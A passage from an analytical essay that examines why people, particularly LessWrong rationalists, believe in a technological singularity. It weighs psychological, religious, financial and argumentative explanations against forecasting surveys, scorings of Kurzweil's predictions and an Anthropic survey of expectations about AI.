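The results are consistent, but the samples are small, and neither the passengers nor the rowers were randomly assigned to their groups. People who can afford to fly may be more optimistic anyway. Earlier experiments on a related question had suggested that a loss of control strengthens belief in a controlling God, but *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a later test in which Hoogeveen and colleagues found no such effect. Their study was a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results are known, so it is harder for researchers to publish only their successes.

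None of these experiments asked about the singularity, but Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues in Helsinki studied a related subject, attitudes to mind uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018) reported four studies with 952 participants. People read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer, where he wakes up. Those who knew a lot of science fiction were much more likely to approve, and people who feared death were also somewhat more likely to approve. The researchers included two measures of rational thinking because people associate uploading with LessWrong, and they ruled out differences in rationality as the cause of their main results.

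*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of 1,007 people, compared approval of the scientist with beliefs about life after death. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who believed that the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, though this feeling accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

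The religious explanation predicts this, since people who already expect an afterlife have less need of a digital one. But the rationalists' explanation fits just as well, because somebody who thinks the mind ends with the body probably also thinks that the mind is something the body does, and might therefore be copied. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. It also measured whether people thought the scientist had acted morally, and a person can approve of uploading without expecting anybody to achieve it.

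### Clever advocates and famous endorsers

Michael Shermer, a historian of science who founded *Skeptic* magazine, has a more general explanation of why intelligent people believe strange things. Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Pessimistic Predictions For Future of AI May be More Hype* reports his view that intelligent people are better than others at defending beliefs they reached for poor reasons. A clever believer argues like a lawyer, gathering whatever helps the case and leaving out the rest, whereas a scientist has to consider all the evidence. Shermer's example is the Nobel prizewinner who speaks with great confidence about a subject he knows nothing about.

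Rationalists accept that this happens. In his 2007 essay "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", Yudkowsky warned that learning about other people's errors gives readers new ways to dismiss arguments they dislike. But a clever sceptic can argue against the singularity just as skilfully, as Aaronson did when he once argued that it was thousands of years away. Shermer was himself speaking outside his field when he said that the AI pessimists have no good arguments.

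To explain belief in the singularity in particular, Shermer has to identify the original poor reason for it. He suggests religion, and especially the wish to live for ever. His thesis therefore depends on the religious explanation and adds a reason why education does not dispel the belief.

People may also trust the singularity because successful people do. Most people cannot check a claim about the future of computing themselves, so they look at who makes it. Horgan lists Altman, Musk, Bezos and Thiel among the rich and powerful men who now accept some version of the idea. Lindsay mentions Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and predicts that people will colonise the galaxy.

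Bayes' rule shows how strong such endorsements are as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and then hears the head of an AI company say that it is. If executives would say this 90% of the time when AGI was near and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 11%. A warning from someone with nothing to gain might be much stronger evidence. If such people would give that warning 20% of the time when AGI was near and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 31%.

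Deference to success is a poor explanation of the singularity's appeal to rationalists. Their most influential writer, Yudkowsky, never went to college and disagrees with Kurzweil about nearly everything except the possibility of superhuman machines. In the Scientific American interview, Yudkowsky said that the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. He also doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging people with computers, noting that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and a car would still be faster. Some rationalists may defer to Yudkowsky instead, but his standing comes from his arguments, not from success in business or science.

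### Thought experiments in place of real ones

One critic who blamed those arguments was a LessWrong member who had run a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays. In a 2015 farewell post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the critic complained that Yudkowsky praises evidence in them but reaches firm conclusions about AI from thought experiments alone.

The writer dismissed as nonsense the common claim that humans could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a human. Physicists cannot picture eleven dimensions, but they can work out what follows from a theory that has them, and people might reason about a superintelligence in the same way. Einstein used thought experiments to explain relativity, but real experiments were needed to prove him right. The writer therefore proposed a rule that a thought experiment should prompt people to look for data but should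 never change their beliefs by itself.

The post presented asteroid research as the right way to study a threat to humanity. Astronomers did not know which asteroids cross Earth's path, so they built telescopes to find out. They sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles at high speed to measure the damage an impact would do.

Members replied at length. One had searched LessWrong for posts about reasoning by analogy and found four, three of which argued against it. They also pointed out that the comparison with asteroids is itself an analogy, and that nobody can run a controlled trial on universes with and without an institute for AI safety. Anyone who studies only what is easy to test may miss the most important questions. Another member said that thought experiments should change people's beliefs, but far less than real experiments do. Mathematical proofs support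 this reply, because they contain no new observations but still give people a good reason to change their minds.

The charge has some force against detailed claims about how a superintelligence would behave. It is weaker as an explanation of belief in the singularity, because the writer still believed in it. They gave all their charitable donations to research on ageing, and were angry that LessWrong was hostile to building AGI that might cure diseases. The writer and LessWrong disagreed about whether AGI would be dangerous, and in 2015 there were few advanced systems on which to test that. Organisations such as METR now regularly run experiments on AI models, so people have less excuse for relying on thought experiments alone.

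### Money and conspiracy

Many recent critics think belief in superintelligence spreads because it is profitable. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. O'Sullivan (2025) described in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only its builders can keep everyone safe. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called human extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

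Lindsay explains who gains from the idea. Investors are paying for data centres, and Morgan Stanley expects the US total to reach $3 trillion by 2029. The safety rules that established companies call for would make it harder for new ones to compete with them. Defence contractors can sell more weapons if governments fear that China will build a superintelligence first.

These incentives are real, but they cannot explain where the belief came from. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had all written about superhuman machines by 2000, long before any company could make money from such ideas. Yudkowsky also wants an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to the training of large new models, which would ruin much of the industry that supposedly benefits from his warnings. Money is a much better explanation of how the idea spread from essays and internet forums to newspapers.

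The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compared belief in AGI with belief in a conspiracy theory in his MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He wrote that a machine that can do everything better than people is "a dream, unmoored from reality", and that once readers see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking "start to leap out".

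Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory is fair to the extent that believers protect the idea from disproof. "AGI" has no agreed definition, so a supporter can always say it has arrived or is imminent. But Kurzweil's bet with Kapor has a deadline and a panel of judges, which conspiracy theories generally lack. The comparison also assumes that AGI is a fantasy. The advances of 2026 have made that assumption harder to defend, though no machine can yet do everything that people can.

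A conspiracy theory, in the ordinary sense, claims that powerful people are secretly deceiving the public. The claim that an industry invented the danger of extinction to enrich itself fits that definition more closely than belief in AGI does. The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026) warns people with good reasons to fear AI against conspiracy theories of their own.

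### The rationalists' own explanation

Rationalists offer a simpler account, in which the conclusion follows from two beliefs they share with most sceptics. They believe that minds are physical, so intelligence comes from what a brain does and not from a soul, and that people keep improving their machines. If both are true, machines should eventually surpass human intelligence unless something stops them. This explains why the idea appeals to atheists without supposing that they miss religion, because people who don't believe in souls lack the most obvious reason to think that a machine could never think.

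In Scientific American, Yudkowsky argued against the objection that human intelligence might be a ceiling, drawing partly on biology and physics. Signals travel along nerve fibres at about a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation in a synapse gives off about a million times the theoretical minimum of heat. He asked why the brain's methods of thinking should be any closer to perfect than its hardware.

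Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. A mutation that brings almost no benefit will not spread through a whole population, so the changes that made our ancestors cleverer must have kept bringing worthwhile gains. Humans also did not need exponentially bigger brains than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky suspects that people are roughly the least intelligent creatures that can build a computer. If a less intelligent species could have done it, he argued, "we'd be having this conversation at that level of intelligence instead".

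He also used chess to test whether people could push a machine past their own level. If they could not, chess programs should have become much harder to improve once the programs could beat the best players. That did not happen, and the programs kept getting better.

Together these arguments make it unlikely that human intelligence is the highest possible, but they are much less informative about how quickly machines will surpass it. The inefficiency of nerves shows that improvement is possible, but not how hard it will be to achieve. The evolutionary evidence covers only the stretch from apes to humans, and returns could diminish after that. Good's intelligence explosion needs a further assumption about how much each improvement helps with the next.

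The premises also cannot fully explain the appeal, because critics such as Dennett and Thorstad could accept them without accepting the conclusion. If minds are physical and machines keep improving, superhuman AI is possible. To think it probable and urgent, people must also judge how difficult the remaining work is.

The history of the rationalist community may explain why so many of its members agree about the singularity. Yudkowsky wrote his essays on reasoning partly so that readers could follow his argument about AI. Readers who thought the argument ridiculous had less reason to stay. A forum that began this way would fill up with people who took superhuman AI seriously, even if better reasoning made nobody more likely to believe in it.

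Rationalists' methods help explain why they often reject the rest of Kurzweil's vision. Adding a detail to a forecast can only make it less likely, but it often makes the story more convincing. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of experts estimated the chance that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would break down completely. Another group gave a higher probability to a breakdown together with a Russian invasion of Poland. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky asked why Horgan had added the cyborg. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 combines superhuman AI with nanobots, brain links and longer lives, and each of these needs its own evidence.

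### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Johannes Kepler favoured the theory that the planets circle the sun partly because he saw the sun as an image of God the Father, which was a bad reason to believe a true theory.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot compares warnings about AI with ancient prophecies. He concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a warning can express an old anxiety and still be correct, so a government would also have to examine the machines themselves.

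When Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether a self-improving machine would keep improving rapidly or stall depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapists in either case, so their escapism is almost no evidence about which will happen. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in a closet. The rational thing to do, he argued, is to open the door and look, though many people think it rational to say no because only children believe in goblins.

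The origin of a belief matters to anyone who relies on other people's opinions. If a thousand people accept the singularity because they fear death, their agreement is no better evidence about computers than one such person's belief. The religious explanation and Shermer's thesis can therefore remove one reason for believing in the singularity, namely that so many clever people do, but they don't affect the arguments for it.

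The same reasoning applies to disbelief, which also has psychological causes. In 2018 studies, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who valued moral purity, were more likely to condemn mind uploading. Leon Kass, who chaired the American President's Council on Bioethics, openly appealed to his disgust when he condemned uploading. His disgust is no better a guide to whether uploading would work than another person's fear of death.

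## How critical rationalist audiences have been

Many of these explanations assume that rationalists accept the singularity uncritically. Believing in it does not show that they are uncritical, because a person can reach a surprising conclusion through careful reasoning. An uncritical audience would fail to check the predictions it heard, adopt all of a leader's opinions, or keep its beliefs when the evidence changed. LessWrong is a good place to look for these faults because its readers have argued about Kurzweil in public for years and have answered surveys about their own beliefs since 2009.

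### Checking Kurzweil's predictions

Yudkowsky posted *Disappointment in the Future* on Overcoming Bias in December 2008, when Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 still had a year to run. He objected to the detail in the predictions, asking, "Where are you pulling all these burdensome details from, anyway?" He did not want readers to conclude that technology is naturally slow. He also warned them against laughing at Kurzweil and then making confident predictions of their own, because the information they would need is often impossible to get.

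His readers scored the list. One counted nine of the 31 items as right on a generous reading and two on a strict one. Another gave Kurzweil six out of seven for purely technical predictions but only five out of 24 for those that depended on what people would buy and use. A third noticed that many of the failures involved speech recognition, the one field in which Kurzweil was an acknowledged expert. A fourth was already asking for a baseline to compare the list with.

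LessWrong's readers later supplied many of the volunteers for Armstrong's two assessments. An editor who featured the 2020 results on the site described the mood there as "sort of 'Post Kurzweil'", since members would be judged on other predictions. The editor still thought the exercise useful as a warning about mistakes members might be making themselves. Before looking at the results, one reader wrote down a guess that 35% to 45% of the verdicts would be "false". About half were, and the reader admitted to having been too optimistic.

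### What dates LessWrong's readers gave

The surveys show that readers did not simply adopt Kurzweil's date of 2045. The first survey, in 2009, had 166 participants and a median singularity date of 2067. The table shows four later surveys.

| Year | People who took part | Median date | Middle half of the dates | Median compared with 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 | 35 years later |
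| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 2060 to 2150 | 45 years later |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 | 5 years earlier |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032 to 2060 | 5 years earlier |

In 2014, at least three-quarters of those who named a year chose 2060 or later. By LessWrong's standards, Kurzweil was an optimist then and slightly cautious by 2023, although he had not changed his date.

The median fell by 50 years, which is hard to reconcile with a failure to update. AI researchers' forecasts moved in the same direction. AI Impacts found that their forecast for human-level AI shifted by only about a year between its 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became much earlier in the next one. They also brought forward the date at which AI could do all of an AI researcher's job by 25 years. Most of them had no particular loyalty to LessWrong, so the most likely cause is that AI had improved faster than people expected,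 rather than a fashion within the group.

*Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put similar questions to the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members discuss how to do the most good. The median answer was 2038.5 for the singularity and 2035 for AGI, though one member thought AGI had much less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving by 2035.

The survey dates have several weaknesses. LessWrong does not specify which kind of singularity it means, and it usually asks respondents to assume that one will happen. Some leave the question blank. In 2014, 2023 and 2024, 15% to 19% fewer people gave a date than answered a question about alien life in the same survey. If all the missing respondents thought the singularity would never come, including them would make the 2024 median later than 2040, but no later than 2060. Many answers are also round guesses. The upper quartile was exactly 2150 in five consecutive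 surveys. In 2011 the organiser worried that an earlier question mentioning 2100 was influencing answers, so he changed the question order after 104 responses, but this made no significant difference.

The larger problem is that people choose whether to take part. The survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and fewer than a tenth as many in 2024, and those who remained seem to have been the keenest. In 2024, 41% had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's main essays, compared with 28% in 2014. Some of the change in the median may therefore reflect who answered. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* calls its demographic data "our best view" of who uses the site, so there is little else to check those data against.

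### Agreement with Yudkowsky

If LessWrong's readers defer to anyone, it is to Yudkowsky. His essays argue confidently for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Most readers are not experts on the subject, so if they deferred to him, they would mostly agree with him. But in 2014 the median reader gave the interpretation a 50% chance of being true, and the middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 75%. All three figures were the same in 2024.

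Readers did not always share Yudkowsky's priorities either. In the 2014 survey, 21% named an engineered pandemic as the global catastrophe they feared most, and 16% named hostile AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement with the mission of his institute at 3.9 and its effectiveness at 3.2.

The same survey contains some evidence of deference. People who thought many-worlds likely also tended to think that somebody now alive would reach the age of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.28. Quantum mechanics is no reason to expect a longer life, so some readers had probably absorbed both ideas from the same essays. But the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the answers, which suggests that Yudkowsky's influence was real and fairly weak.

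Reading about errors of reasoning doesn't reliably prevent them either. The 2024 survey tested readers for the mistake that experts made at the 1982 forecasting congress, rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. It divided people by whether they were born on an odd or an even day of the month. One group rated possible tariffs and government spending cuts separately, giving them average chances of 36% and 23%. The other group gave both together 26%. With only about a hundred people in each group, the three-point difference could easily be chance. But the figure for both should have been well below 23%, unless people thought the cuts would almost never happen without the tariffs.

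### Soft criticism and excuses

Some of Kurzweil's allies did go easy on him. Greg Fish described their approach in *the subtle love-hate relationship with ray kurzweil* (World of Weird Things, 2010). After Kurzweil made a bold claim, they would remind readers how clever and well read he was, concede that his predictions could be "a little too aggressive", and politely offer a more realistic estimate. Fish named Michael Vassar, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, Michael Anissimov, and the transhumanist writer George Dvorsky.

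Kurzweil had prompted this by claiming that a million lines of code would be enough to reverse-engineer the brain. Fish compared the claim to scanning the alphabet into a computer and expecting to reproduce the Oxford Dictionary. He thought the allies were doing "damage control", because such a claim could make all research on simulating brains look ridiculous.

The allies gave their real opinions openly. They published their corrections on their own blogs, and Anissimov had listed seven apparently failed predictions earlier that year. Dvorsky went further and argued that paying too much attention to Kurzweil distracted people from more serious researchers. Their politeness still had a drawback, because newspapers reported Kurzweil's claims to millions of people, few of whom would ever read a correction on a transhumanist blog.

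Other defenders made worse arguments. One reader of *Disappointment in the Future* thought Kurzweil's list still looked "surprisingly doable" with a year to go, if exponential growth brings 90% of the progress in the last 10% of the time. But even if technology doubled every year, only about half of a decade's growth would come in the final year, and getting 90% would take tenfold growth every year. Another reader deferred to success, answering Yudkowsky that Kurzweil was rich and famous and Yudkowsky was not.

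A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that Kurzweil "deserves some slack" and blamed the low scores on the scorers' ignorance of technology and their "defensive pessimism", meaning that they expected little in order to avoid disappointment. The commenter also wondered whether this was why Armstrong had decided to check the predictions. Someone who reasons like this could never discover that Kurzweil was wrong, because they would treat every bad score as evidence against the scorer. But these were a few comments among many, and other commenters on the same posts proposed better ways to score him.

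### Checking their own belief

LessWrong's readers could easily criticize Kurzweil because few of them relied on his curves. The intelligence explosion is a better test of how critical they are, since many of them believe in it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, one reader understood why a self-improving machine would be dangerous but doubted that one would suddenly take off. The reader did not see how anyone could argue for a sudden takeoff without knowing more about why brains are so intelligent.

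Kurzweil's score on predictions about keyboards and eyeglasses can't show what will happen once machines do AI research, and neither can a good record on particular AI milestones. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who used to run LessWrong's survey, reviewed how AI experts had done on 32 milestones they forecast six years before ChatGPT. He thought the broadest summary of their record was "just right". But an expert could correctly predict when a machine would write a school essay and still be entirely wrong about the effects of automating AI research.

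Some believers have begun to record forecasts more closely related to the explosion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey meant to track something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

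Recording forecasts in advance and publishing the errors is good practice, but the survey is still a weak test of the explosion, because someone who expected steady progress with no explosion could have predicted the same test scores for 2025. The two views differ most about what happens after machines can do most of the research, so forecasts for the years just before that provide little evidence for one view over the other.

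### The same test for the critics

Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* accuses critics of focusing on enthusiasts' worst statements and ignoring the better arguments. Transpolitica is not neutral, since it campaigns for using technology to transform human life, but it admits that enthusiasts often treat predicted dates as certain, exaggerate, and neglect the risks.

The accusation is fair to Pigliucci, whose essay addresses a single chapter by Kurzweil, and to Horgan, who mistook Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple. Thorstad, who answered Chalmers and Bostrom, and Aaronson, who argued with Yudkowsky directly, do not deserve it. Transpolitica also attributes the critics' resistance partly to fear of death and a lingering hope that people have souls. Horgan explains belief in the singularity in much the same way, and neither explanation does much to settle who is right.

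Critics have seldom made predictions that could prove them wrong. Kapor's bet against Kurzweil is the clearest exception. Aaronson's few thousand years was not a real estimate, and Fish gave no date. A sceptic who says only that Kurzweil has not proved his case does not need to give a date, because the burden of proof is on Kurzweil. But calling superhuman machines a fantasy, or very far off, is also a prediction, and without a date it is harder to score than anything in Kurzweil's books.

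Aaronson has revised his view most openly. Quiggin still republishes his 2005 review, and Horgan, though more alarmed than he used to be, still calls the singularity a cult. These three cannot represent all the critics, and nobody seems to have surveyed the sceptic movement about the singularity year after year. The rationalists have left a much better record of checking their beliefs, partly because they enjoy forecasting and scoring one another. Their mistakes are therefore easier to find, but their conclusion could still be wrong.

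### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as "The AI expectations gap", 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff are the kind of believers sceptics suspect of being credulous, though they are not a sample of rationalists.

The gap does not show which group is credulous. Anthropic's staff work with AI every day and may know about the company's unreleased models. They also have a financial interest in its success, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to apply there. The public has less at stake and less information. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve, which neither could look up.

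The percentages can also make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they count people without measuring how confident each person is. If everyone at Anthropic thought the chance was 55% and every other American thought it was 45%, everyone at Anthropic would answer yes to a yes-or-no question and everyone else would answer no, although their estimates would differ by only 10 percentage points.

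Anthropic's figure also covers only the staff who chose to answer. When Grace (2024) presented AI Impacts' survey of researchers in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% had responded and that those unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. Any voluntary survey about AI could have the same problem. If half of Anthropic's staff had responded, for example, the share of all staff who expected a Nobel-level discovery could be from about 46% to 96%.
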